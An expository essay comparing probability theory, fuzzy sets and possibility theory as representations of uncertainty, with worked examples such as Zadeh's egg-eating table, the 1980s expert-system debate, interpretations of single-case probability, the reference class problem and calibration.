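# Probability and possibility as representations of uncertainty in reasoning systems

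## What are probability, possibility and fuzzy sets?

Probability theory and possibility theory are two mathematical systems for reasoning about statements whose truth is uncertain. Both assign these statements numbers from 0 to 1, but they combine the numbers differently. If two alternatives exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, and the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. In possibility theory, the possibility that at least one of two alternatives is true is the larger of their two possibilities, and any number of rival alternatives can have a possibility of 1 at once. Possibility theory grew out of the theory of fuzzy sets, which are sets that things can belong to by degrees. For example, a person can belong partly to the set of tall people. Designers of reasoning programs have used all of these ideas, and in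 the 1980s they argued over whether they needed anything beyond probability.

### Possible worlds and evidence

Suppose we want to know how many eggs a man named Hans ate for breakfast. Each answer is a *possible world*, a complete and consistent way that the system under study could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* limits a world to the features that matter in the context, so a world here is complete even if it leaves out whether Hans salted his eggs. A statement corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and probability theorists call such a set an *event*. "Hans ate at least four eggs" is the set {4, 5, 6, …}. Its negation is the set of all other worlds, "A or B" is the union of two sets, and "A and B" is their overlap.

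Evidence rules out possible worlds. For example, knowing that the house held only six eggs that morning rules out every world with seven or more. Ruspini (2013), in *Possibility as Similarity*, a conference paper from about 1990 that went online much later, calls the remaining worlds the *evidential set*. A statement follows from the evidence if it is true in all of these worlds, and the evidence refutes it if it is true in none. If anything from one to six eggs is still open, "at least four eggs" is true in some of the remaining worlds and false in others, so in classical logic it is simply undecided. Probability and possibility go further by adding structure to the worlds.

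### Probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. In the form that Huber, in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, states them, a probability measure P is a function on events that obeys three rules, where W is the set of all possible worlds:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(W) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B exclude each other.

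Mathematicians usually add a fourth axiom that extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events.

Mathematicians call an additive function of this kind a measure. Length, area and weight are also measures. P is like a kilogram of sand spread over the worlds, where the sand on two separate patches weighs the sum of their individual weights. Because the total is fixed, any sand removed from A must be added outside A. Therefore P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so the probability of an event determines the probability of its negation. If A and B overlap, adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

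The rules of probability don't determine what a probability represents. Kolmogorov meant his basic concepts to be "devoid of any empirical meaning", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* puts it. Heckerman's memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), separates two interpretations that share the same rules. A probability can be the long-run fraction of some outcome in repeated experiments, or one person's degree of belief.

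### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set either includes an object or excludes it, but many everyday classes have no clear boundary. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) gives the example of the class of animals, which clearly includes dogs and excludes rocks, but has an ambiguous relation to starfish and bacteria. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, proposed replacing yes-or-no membership with a *membership function*, which gives each object a degree of membership from 0 to 1. A *fuzzy set* is a class with such a function. For the numbers "much greater than 1", he suggested a degree of 0 for 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called these values precise but subjective, since another person could choose different ones.

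Zadeh then extended the operations on ordinary sets to degrees of membership. An object's membership in "not A" is 1 minus its membership in A. Its membership in "A or B" is the larger of its two degrees, and its membership in "A and B" is the smaller. When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules reduce to the ordinary ones. With degrees in between, a set can overlap its complement, which an ordinary set never does. For example, the number 10 belongs to "much greater than 1" to degree 0.2 and to that set's complement to degree 0.8, so it belongs to both to degree 0.2.

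Zadeh insisted that the idea was "completely nonstatistical in nature". The number 10 is known exactly, and no experiment would reveal more about it. The degree arises because "much greater" is vague, which is why later writers treat it as a degree of truth.

A fuzzy set becomes a statement about something unknown when someone uses it to convey information. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, illustrated this with the sentence "John is young". His curve for "young" stays at 1 up to age 20, falls to 0.5 at 30 and reaches 0 at 40, with a value of about 0.7 at 28. If John is known to be 28, then 0.7 measures how well the word "young" fits him. If a listener knows only that John is young, Zadeh proposed taking the same 0.7 as the degree to which it is possible that John is 28. Zadeh acknowledged that this second use is a postulate, and he could not prove that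 people's sense of how possibilities combine agrees with the rules for fuzzy sets.

### Possibility and necessity

A *possibility distribution*, written π, gives every world a degree from 0 to 1. A world at 0 is excluded, and a world at 1 has nothing known against it. At least one world must stand at 1, since otherwise the information would count to some extent against every way things could be. From π one obtains two functions on events:

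- The *possibility measure* Π(A) is the largest value of π among the worlds in A.
- The *necessity measure* is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

(With infinitely many worlds there may be no largest value, and the least upper bound takes its place.) Π(A) is the degree to which the event is not excluded. N(A) is the degree to which it is certain, and an event is certain exactly so far as its negation is excluded. The definition of Π leads at once to the rule that marks off this calculus from probability:

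Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

The most possible world in a union of two events is the most possible world in one of them, so the union is exactly as possible as the more possible event. Adding a second alternative that is no more possible than the first therefore leaves the possibility unchanged, whereas adding a mutually exclusive alternative increases the probability by that alternative's full probability.

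In the simplest case, the evidential set, every world inside the set has π = 1 and every world outside it has π = 0. Π(A) is then 1 if A is consistent with the evidence and 0 otherwise, while N(A) is 1 if the evidence entails A and 0 otherwise, as Dubois and Prade explain in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*. With intermediate values of π, consistency and entailment become matters of degree.

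Some world has π = 1, and it lies either in A or outside it, so at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) equals 1. If both do, N(A) and N(not A) are both 0, meaning that neither the event nor its negation is excluded. P(A) and P(not A) cannot both be 1 or both be 0, because they must sum to 1. Π(A) = 1 means only that A is not excluded, so N is also needed to express how certain A is, and N(A) depends on Π(not A). If N(A) is above 0, then Π(A) is 1.

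The numbers in π also carry less information than the numbers in P. Taking a maximum requires only knowing which of two degrees is higher, so verbal grades such as "excluded", "doubtful" and "open" would rank events as well as decimals do. In *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, Dubois and Prade describe a qualitative branch of the theory, which uses only the order of the degrees, and a quantitative branch, in which their sizes matter.

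### How many eggs can Hans eat?

Later writers often repeat an example from Zadeh's 1978 paper, the statement "Hans ate X eggs for breakfast". Zadeh took the possibility π of a number of eggs to be the ease with which Hans can eat that many, and P to be the probability that he does.

| Number of eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility π | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
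| Probability P | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities sum to 1. The possibilities sum to 6, and that total has no significance.

The probability of the event "at least four eggs" is the sum of the probabilities from four upwards, which is 0. Its possibility is the largest of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 1. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of the negation, "at most three eggs". That possibility is 1, so the necessity is 0. The same steps give the other rows below, if nine or more eggs count as impossible.

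| Event | P | Π | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two eggs | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| At least four eggs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least five eggs | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| At most six eggs | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

"Hans eats at least four eggs" has probability 0 and possibility 1. These values are consistent because probability describes what Hans does, while possibility describes what he could manage. "Exactly two" is very probable but has necessity 0, since he could as easily eat one or three. "At most six" has some necessity because seven eggs would be hard for him to eat.

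The egg example has a weakness as an introduction to uncertainty. Dubois and Prade remark that ease is a matter of feasibility, while the economist G. L. S. Shackle had earlier used graded possibility to mean plausibility, or how well an answer fits what somebody knows. An observer who had seen the probability row would find four eggs this morning quite implausible, although Hans could eat them easily. Both readings use the same calculus. Zadeh noted that "ease" is only a figure of speech when applied to John's age.

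The two rows are not wholly unrelated. What cannot happen will not happen often, and Zadeh put this into what he called the possibility/probability consistency principle. It scores the fit between the rows by multiplying each possibility by the matching probability and adding the results:

γ = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … + πₙpₙ.

For Hans the score is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1, a perfect fit, because all the probability lies on numbers of eggs that are fully possible. If he were sure to eat eight eggs, the score would be 0.2. If all eight numbers were equally probable, it would be 0.75.

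This is a weak requirement. An event can have high possibility and low probability, as the column for four eggs shows. Neither row determines the other. With the same possibilities, γ would also be 1 if Hans always ate exactly four eggs, and if every number had possibility 1, γ would be 1 for any probabilities. Zadeh set no threshold for γ, and he wrote that the principle "is not a precise law" but a rough version of the observation that making an event less possible tends to make it less probable, and not the other way round.

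### A common error about "and"

Since Π takes the maximum for "or", it is tempting to suppose that it takes the minimum for "and". Peter Cheeseman, a leading defender of probability in artificial intelligence, listed that equality among the rules of possibility theory. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a reply from the 1980s that also went online late, answered that it is wrong. What holds in general is an inequality:

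Π(A and B) ≤ min(Π(A), Π(B)).

The equality fails in the Hans example. "He ate an even number of eggs" has possibility 1 because two and four each have possibility 1. "He ate an odd number" also has possibility 1, because of one and three. The minimum is therefore 1, but the possibility that the number was both even and odd is 0. "A and B" requires a single world in which both are true, and the world that makes A possible may not be the one that makes B possible. The minimum is safe for fuzzy sets because both membership degrees belong to the same object.

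Dubois and Prade add that the equality cannot simply be imposed. If "or" always took the maximum and "and" always took the minimum, both rules would have to hold for A and its negation. Since "A or not A" has possibility 1, the larger of Π(A) and Π(not A) would be 1. Since "A and not A" has possibility 0, the smaller would be 0. Every statement would be either certainly true or certainly false, so the theory could not represent uncertainty. Possibility measures are therefore not *truth-functional*, meaning that the value of a compound statement does not always follow from the values of its parts.

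Zadeh showed in 1978 that the possibility of A and B together is never larger than the smaller of their separate possibilities. The two are equal when A and B concern variables that do not interact, meaning that the possibility of each pair of values is the smaller of the values' separate possibilities. Suppose the number of eggs Hans eats and the number of coffees his neighbour drinks do not interact. If six eggs or more has possibility 0.6 and four coffees or more has possibility 0.8, then both together have possibility 0.6. Similarly, P(A and B) is never larger than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and it equals their product only when the events are independent. For necessity, the roles of "and" and "or" are reversed, so N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)) always holds, while N(A or B) can exceed both N(A) and N(B). For example, "Hans ate an odd number of eggs" and "Hans ate an even number of eggs"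 each have necessity 0, but "Hans ate an odd or even number of eggs" has necessity 1.

### From potential surprise to expert systems

Others graded possibility before Zadeh. Between 1940 and 1970 Shackle built a theory of decision on *potential surprise*, the degree to which a person would disbelieve an event. Potential surprise is a degree of impossibility. An event is as surprising as its least surprising realisation, which is the maximum rule for possibility restated in terms of impossibility. The philosopher David Lewis compared possible worlds by their closeness to a given one in his 1973 book on statements such as "if I were rich, I would buy a boat". Zadeh took his own route, from fuzzy sets in 1965 to possibility distributions in 1978. Dubois and Prade, two computer scientists in Toulouse, date the finished theory to their own 1988 book, which treated possibility and necessity as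 a pair.

By then the theory had become part of a dispute in artificial intelligence. The dispute arose over *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment with rules of the form "if this finding, then that diagnosis". Such rules are seldom certain, and designers needed numbers for their strength. Heckerman, who came to Stanford in the early 1980s trained in physics, recalls being surprised when he was told that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty. *Certainty factors*, which were supposed to be better, were numbers from −1 to 1 that the medical program MYCIN used for how far a finding should shift belief in a diagnosis. One practical complaint against probability was that N yes-or-no variables have 2^N combinations, and no physician could supply a probability for each. According to *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013), another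 1980s text dated by its later online release, most researchers on rule-based systems had so far found probability unappealing.

Cheeseman and Judea Pearl began the defence of probability against its critics at a conference in 1984. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that "probability is all that is needed", provided one treats it as a measure of belief and not as a frequency. Its companion paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (Cheeseman, 1985), argued that fuzzy methods filled a gap that only the frequency interpretation had created. *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) replied that probability cannot express a sentence like "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "likely" and "young" are vague. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Dennis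 Lindley (1987) maintained that probability could do better anything the alternatives could do. Dubois and Prade wanted to enlarge the probabilistic framework while keeping its laws wherever they apply.

Advocates of probability and of possibility both found support in MYCIN's numbers. Heckerman found in 1985 that a simple formula turns a certainty factor into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the diagnosis is true than if it is false. The converted numbers closely matched MYCIN's rules of combination. Dubois and Prade pointed out that MYCIN's separate degrees of belief and disbelief partly obey the rules for necessity. In practice, probability became the dominant approach. Heckerman, an advocate of probability, gives most of the credit to Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which variables bear directly on which others and so reduce how many numbers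 an expert must supply. Working systems such as Pathfinder, which diagnosed lymph-node diseases, then answered the objection that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system.

### The contrast between the two

Some researchers thought the dispute was misconceived because the two calculi serve different purposes. *Integrating Case Based And Rule Based Reasoning* (Dutta and Bonissone, 2013), which also dates from about 1990, gives the clearest short statement of this view. Soumitra Dutta and Piero Bonissone had built a program that reasoned about corporate takeovers from both rules and precedents, and they credited their account of the two theories to a private communication from Ruspini.

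On Dutta and Bonissone's account, probabilistic reasoning measures the set of worlds in which a hypothesis is true. The measure expresses the hypothesis's tendency or propensity to be true, but doesn't guarantee that it is true in a particular case. Its natural use is in choosing decisions that are best in the long run. Possibilistic reasoning deals with single situations and is based on similarity, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely one world resembles another. It is used to find a statement that resembles the hypothesis and does hold, usually a less specific one. In the case of Hans, probabilistic reasoning would assign a probability to "exactly four eggs", while possibilistic reasoning would be used to find a similar statement that the evidence supports, such as "about four". Dutta and Bonissone concluded that the two are "complementary rather than competitive".

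The contrast combines claims that could hold independently of each other. Dutta and Bonissone themselves allow a subjective reading of probability, as a gamble on whether a hypothesis is actually true, and such a gamble can concern one breakfast or a thousand. Shackle's potential surprise grades possibilities without measuring how closely worlds resemble each other. The following sections test the contrast, starting with what a probability can mean for a single case.

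## What can a probability say about a single case?

Suppose a surgeon gives an operation a 0.7 probability of success, a banker gives a merger the same probability, and an engineer gives it to the first flight of a new rocket. Each will either succeed or fail, and neither outcome corresponds to 0.7. What 0.7 means in each case depends on how we interpret probability. Philosophers have interpreted it as a long-run frequency, a degree of belief or a physical tendency. Dutta and Bonissone hold that probability suits the long run and possibility suits the single case, but only some of these interpretations support their view.

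### Long-run frequency

The simplest frequency reading identifies a probability with a proportion in an actual group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who concluded from the shares of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". If 700 of a hospital's 1,000 operations succeeded, the probability of success in that group is 0.7, which anyone can check by counting. This reading gives odd results for small groups. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it is, and a rocket that flies only once has a probability of success of either 0 or 1.

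The mathematician Richard von Mises replaced the actual group with an idealised infinite sequence of results, which he called a *Kollektiv*. The relative frequency of each outcome must approach a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any subsequence that a gambler could pick out by looking only at earlier results. A sequence that alternates between success and failure breaks the second condition. Its overall frequency of success is 1/2, but a gambler who bets on success only after failures would win every time. Critics objected that real sequences are always finite. Von Mises answered in his 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, that every real straight line is finite too, and geometry still uses infinite ones.

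On this reading, "the probability is 0.7" is true if the limit is 0.7, and it describes the sequence, not any one patient's operation. Von Mises accepted this, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He also refused to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth, because that question belongs to no series of repeated observations. The same problem arises for Mobil's attempt to take over the rival oil company Marathon in 1981, which Dutta and Bonissone discuss, because it happened only once. A frequentist could give it a probability only as a member of some sequence, such as takeovers that meet an antitrust suit, and the number would describe the sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that von Mises understated the restriction, because by his definition "probability of death"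 also has no meaning for any finite group, even one of a million people.

### Propensity

Physicists give probabilities to single events, such as a probability of 1/2 that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. To make sense of such statements, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a *propensity*, a physical tendency of an experimental set-up. In his early version, a set-up for tossing a fair coin has a propensity to produce long sequences in which half the tosses are heads. The probability still concerns repeated tosses, but the set-up has this propensity even if nobody carries them out.

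Ronald Giere in 1973 and Popper in 1990 attached propensities to single occasions. On this version, a fair die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three at the next throw. On Popper's early version, it has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of many throws. On the single-occasion version, 0.7 is true of the rocket's first flight if this rocket, in this weather and with these valves, has a tendency of that strength to reach orbit, even if nobody ever builds another. Dutta and Bonissone describe probability as a "tendency or propensity" without choosing between the versions, but the choice matters because their contrast is consistent only with Popper's early version.

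Single-occasion propensities are hard to test. One flight yields one success or failure, and if the propensity has no fixed connection with frequencies, it is unclear what other flights would show about it. The philosopher Donald Gillies calls such claims metaphysical rather than scientific. Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty in 1985. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, because causes do not act backwards in time. Yet the probability calculus allows probabilities in both directions, and Bayes' theorem uses the probability of a positive test given illness to calculate the probability of illness given a positive test. Doctors need the latter to make a diagnosis, so it is doubtful that propensities can be all that medicine means by probability, or even that they obey the usual axioms.

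### Betting prices

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s took a probability to be one person's degree of belief, and measured it by betting. On de Finetti's definition, a banker gives the merger a probability of 0.7 if 70 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the merger goes through. The operation, the rocket and Napoleon's existence get probabilities in the same way, and none of them has to be repeatable. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, cites Barack Obama, who described the intelligence on whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound raided in 2011 as "a 55/45 situation".

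Measuring belief through bets has practical problems. A large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep the bettor awake, and some people would buy a ticket only at a lower price than they would sell it for. It is also less clear what could make such a number right. The banker's 0.7 depends on her information, and a colleague with the same information may say 0.5 without either of them misreporting a fact. The minimum requirement is coherence. Someone whose prices break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which is the basis of the Dutch book argument discussed later. De Finetti's strictest followers require little more than coherence and a rule for revising beliefs, so even quite wild opinions can meet their standard. Ramsey wanted a further standard, which judges a belief about a single case by a frequency. He held that if someone concludes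 that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever it is yellow, their best degree of belief would generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

De Finetti also proved that single-case bets can commit a person to beliefs about frequencies. Suppose someone betting on a series of coin tosses considers any two sequences with the same number of heads equally probable. The tosses are then *exchangeable* for her, and she must be certain that the frequency of heads would approach some limit. If she learned that the limit was 0.3, she would have to give each toss a 0.3 probability of heads. This link between the frequency in a group and the probability of a single case requires only that she has no reason to distinguish between the tosses, even if they differ physically.

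Probabilities for single cases can commit a person to surprisingly strong claims about the long run. Kyburg (2013), in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, a 1980s paper that went online late, imagines someone who knows nothing about the balls in an urn. She gives the first ball a probability of 0.01 of being purple, and the second a probability of 0.02 if the first is purple. If she treats the balls as exchangeable, her expected value for the long-run share of purple balls is 0.01, and her expected value for its square is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the standard deviation is 0.01. A quantity can lie ten or more standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1%, so she must be at least 99% sure that no more than 11% of the balls will be purple in the long run. Kyburg concludes that exact degrees of belief seem to contain more knowledge than the people who hold them have.

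### One person, several frequencies

In practice, people usually base a single-case probability on the frequency in a group. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie also belonged to many other groups. The *reference class problem* is that the same person or event belongs to several groups with different frequencies, and the data do not show which group to use.

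*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo where only 10 paid for admission. Alfred is a former boy scout and a Canadian. Of the 10 scouts in the crowd, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. The probability that Alfred sneaked in is 0.99 based on the whole crowd, 0.1 based on the scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians.

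In this version, the counts show that Alfred paid. Ten people paid, including nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who was both, so he paid. If 20 people had paid instead, the counts would not require an overlap, and 0.98, 0.1 and 0.33 would again be competing answers.

Von Mises had argued that a Mr Smith belongs to many classes with different death rates. In a review of von Mises, C. D. Broad (1937) pointed out that this difficulty is separate from the one about meaning. On von Mises' definition, "the probability that Mr Smith survives the year" would be meaningless even if Smith belonged to only one class, because the frequency would still describe the class and not him.

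Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when the classes are nested, since a frequency for Canadian scouts would override one for scouts in general. But neither of Alfred's two groups lies inside the other, and he is the only person in both. If 10 scouts and 3 Canadians are too few to be reliable, the rule falls back on the whole crowd, which gives 0.98, although most people in both smaller groups paid. Narrowing the class further does not help in general. Dawid considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. As one adds facts about Sam, fewer people match him, until only Sam is left, and there is little evidence that the frequency stabilizes along the way.

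More data would not always remove the choice either. In another of Dawid's examples, Karl, a student who fails 10% of his examinations, is about to take one in statistics, which 60% of students fail. Someone who knows only Karl's record can reasonably treat his examinations as exchangeable and give him a 0.1 probability of failing, while someone who knows only the failure rate in statistics can reasonably give him 0.6. Someone who knows both has to combine them, and Dawid notes that the general method for this requires advanced mathematics.

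Kyburg kept the link with frequencies but replaced exact probabilities with intervals. Each interval depends on a statement and a body of knowledge, and formal rules use that knowledge to pick the reference class. If someone knows only that between 30% and 40% of the balls in an urn are black, the probability that the next ball is black is the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. This person should not sell a one-dollar ticket on black for less than 30 cents or buy one for more than 40. Two people with the same knowledge must arrive at the same interval, so the probability is not subjective. The theory therefore applies to single cases, but the result depends on the rules for choosing the class, and Kyburg reported working computer rules for only one kind of database.

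Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the propensity and subjectivist interpretations face this problem as well as frequentism. A propensity depends on how one describes the set-up, and a subjectivist who wants her degrees of belief to follow the evidence must decide which frequencies to follow. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so that Alfred can have one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, without contradiction. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which one a ticket inspector should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for medicine, that calling a patient's probability a degree of belief rather than a propensity leaves open which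 objective facts should constrain the belief.

### Checking single-case forecasts

A subjectivist can answer Dutta and Bonissone that the price of a ticket on this merger is a judgement about this merger. A frequentist can accept that and still ask how anyone would know whether the price was a good one, since any such event has at most one outcome to observe. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who either dies within the next year or does not. Either result is compatible with a forecast of 0.3 and with one of 0.6. Similarly, the fact that bin Laden was in the compound doesn't show whether 55% was too low.

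Many forecasts together can be wrong in a way that shows. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls forecasts *calibrated* on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6, about 60 should happen. Suppose that three doctors forecast the recovery of the same ten patients:

| | Patients 1–5 | Patients 6–10 | Total |
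|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's forecasts | 0.8 each | 0.2 each | 5 |
| Ben's forecasts | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 5 |
| Clara's forecasts | 0.2 each | 0.8 each | 5 |
| Actual recoveries | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All three are calibrated over the ten patients, although Clara's forecasts are the wrong way round. A stricter test, which is what many people mean by calibration, is applied to each forecast value separately. Anna passes, because four of the five patients she put at 0.8 recovered and one of the five she put at 0.2. Clara fails, because only one of her five patients at 0.8 recovered. Ben also passes, since five of his ten patients at 0.5 recovered, but his forecasts lack what statisticians call *sharpness*, because they don't distinguish between patients. For the first five patients alone, his forecasts predict 2.5 recoveries, but there were 4.

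Ten patients are enough to do the arithmetic but too few to judge a doctor. Höltgen calculates that if a forecaster's numbers are on average 0.2 too high over a whole population, they will look less than 0.05 too high in at most about a tenth of all samples of 200 cases, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500.

The cases used to check calibration don't have to be repetitions of each other. A weather model's forecasts can be calibrated even if it never receives the same measurements twice. Dawid's tests even allow events of different kinds, so one could score an analyst on a merger, a rocket launch and an election together. This weakens the frequentist's reply, because checking requires many judgements but not a repeatable set-up.

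Dawid extends the tests by letting the examiner use any information the forecaster had at the time to choose groups of cases, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. Frequencies then almost determine the number for each case, without any assumption that true individual probabilities exist. However, the result holds only in the limit, and the numbers depend on the information used and usually can't be computed.

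Calibration also gives a sense in which decisions based on probabilities are best in the long run. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1, and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at each value, no other threshold gives a lower total loss over the days they cover. The walker can infer from calibrated forecasts how many of those days will be wet, but not which ones.

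A calibrated score of 0.5 does not by itself establish that each person who receives it has a 50% chance. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people who interpret scores this way give no argument for the step from the group to the individual. Patient 1 has a score of 0.5 from Ben and 0.8 from Anna, and both doctors are calibrated at each value they use, so this interpretation would give Patient 1 two different chances. This is the reference class problem again, since each doctor puts Patient 1 in a different group.

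Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less severe when forecasts cover many people. If two models disagree substantially about many people, we can split those people into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability. In at least one group, the actual frequency can't match both models, so the data count against at least one model and show where to correct it. Two models therefore can't stay equally well supported while disagreeing widely about a large share of the population, though they can still disagree about a particular person.

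Dutta and Bonissone's claim thus holds for frequencies but not for subjective probabilities, which don't need a repeatable set-up. But with both kinds of probability, the chance that one or the other of two events that can't both happen will occur is the sum of their separate probabilities. If 10 of 100 launches fail at ignition and 20 fail in flight, then 30 fail. An engineer who gives the two failures probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 for a single launch must also give 0.3 to "one or the other", because a ticket on either failure pays the same as two separate tickets, one on each. Höltgen shows that calibration leads to the same rule, since a forecaster who is calibrated on each failure separately stays calibrated on the combined event only if she gives it the sum of her two probabilities.

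## What does a degree of possibility mean?

An engineer who gives a launch failure a probability of 0.3 can point to the record of past launches, or name the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the launch fails. It is less obvious what could support a possibility of 0.6. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, made this a central criticism of possibility theory, arguing that without a clear interpretation nobody can assess the degrees, understand conclusions that contain them or justify the rules for combining them. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), who defend the theory, admitted in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* that numerical possibility had few *operational definitions*, procedures that tie a number to something people do or observe. Giang (2016), in *Subjective foundation of possibility theory*, says most AI researchers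 still use only probability partly because possibility theory lacks agreed foundations.

Several answers to the charge exist, and they disagree about what would make 0.6 right and 0.7 wrong.

### A word as an elastic restriction

Zadeh described a possibility distribution as an "elastic constraint" on the values of a variable. "John is over 180 cm tall" either allows a height or rules it out, whereas "John is tall" allows heights to different degrees. A listener who knows nothing else about John's height takes each height's degree of membership in "tall" as its possibility, so a possibility of 0.6 for 178 cm is right if it matches how well "tall" describes that height.

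In *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, Dubois and Prade (2015) defend the step from the word to the unknown height with the principle of *minimal specificity*, which is that we shouldn't rule anything out without a reason. The listener knows only the word, so a degree below 0.6 would rule out 178 cm more firmly than she has reason to. This justifies the step once we have the membership curve, but it doesn't determine the curve itself.

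A common way to draw the curve is to start from clear cases and let membership fall with distance d from them, for example as 1/(1 + d). Suppose everyone from 190 cm upwards is clearly tall. A man of 185 cm then has a degree of 0.67 if we measure distance in units of 10 cm, and 0.5 if we use units of 5 cm. Both curves put the heights in the same order, and only evidence about how people use the word could favour one of them. Walley found that the degrees in Zadeh's own work varied in the same way. In one example Zadeh defined "likely" so that a probability of 0.8 had a degree of 0.9, and in the next example he gave the same probability a degree of 0.5, without explaining either choice. The curve also depends on context, since "young" covers different ages when we say someone is young to be walking and when we say someone is young to be retiring.

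### Plausibility as an order

Another answer is that only the order of the degrees has meaning. Lewis ordered worlds by closeness in this way, and Shackle's idea of surprise suggests a simple way to test the order, by asking someone which of two events would surprise her more. On this reading, a degree of 0.6 can't be distinguished from 0.7 unless another world has a degree in that range. Any relabelling that preserves the order and leaves 0 and 1 in place expresses the same opinion.

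Such an order can come from rules of thumb. Dubois and Prade interpret "if A, then generally B" as Π(A and B) > Π(A and not B), so that the most plausible example of the rule is more plausible than any exception. Take the rules that birds generally fly and that penguins generally don't, and suppose that some animal is a bird. Minimal specificity puts each world as high as the rules allow:

- An ordinary bird that flies breaks no rule, so it goes on the top level.
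- An ordinary bird that doesn't fly and a penguin that doesn't fly both go on the second level, because the first rule requires them to be below the top.
- A penguin that flies goes on the third level, because the second rule requires it to be below the penguin that doesn't fly.

We could label the levels 1, 2/3 and 1/3, but Dubois and Prade say that using numbers here is a matter of convenience, and 1, 0.9 and 0.1 would work just as well.

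The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* contain more information than an order. A rank is a whole number that measures disbelief. A world that nobody has reason to disbelieve has rank 0, less believable worlds have higher ranks, and an impossible world has an infinite rank. An event has the lowest rank among its worlds, as with Shackle's potential surprise. We can convert ranks to degrees of possibility by raising a fixed number between 0 and 1 to the power of the rank. If that number is 0.5, ranks 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

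Spohn also connected ranks to very small probabilities. If each step of rank divides the probability by ten, an event of rank 3 has a probability of about 0.001 and an event of rank 5 has about 0.00001. The probability that one or the other occurs is about 0.00101, so adding the probabilities gives almost the same result as taking their maximum. This gives a rank an empirical meaning, but only while the events are few and rare. A thousand mutually exclusive events of rank 3 could have a total probability of 1.

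The kind of scale determines which calculations make sense:

| Scale | What matters | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Order or verbal grades | Which degree is higher | Comparison, maximum, minimum |
| Spohn's ranks | Number of steps of disbelief | Comparison, maximum, minimum, adding and subtracting ranks |
| Numbers from 0 to 1 | Size of each degree | Comparison, maximum, minimum, multiplication, comparison with probabilities |

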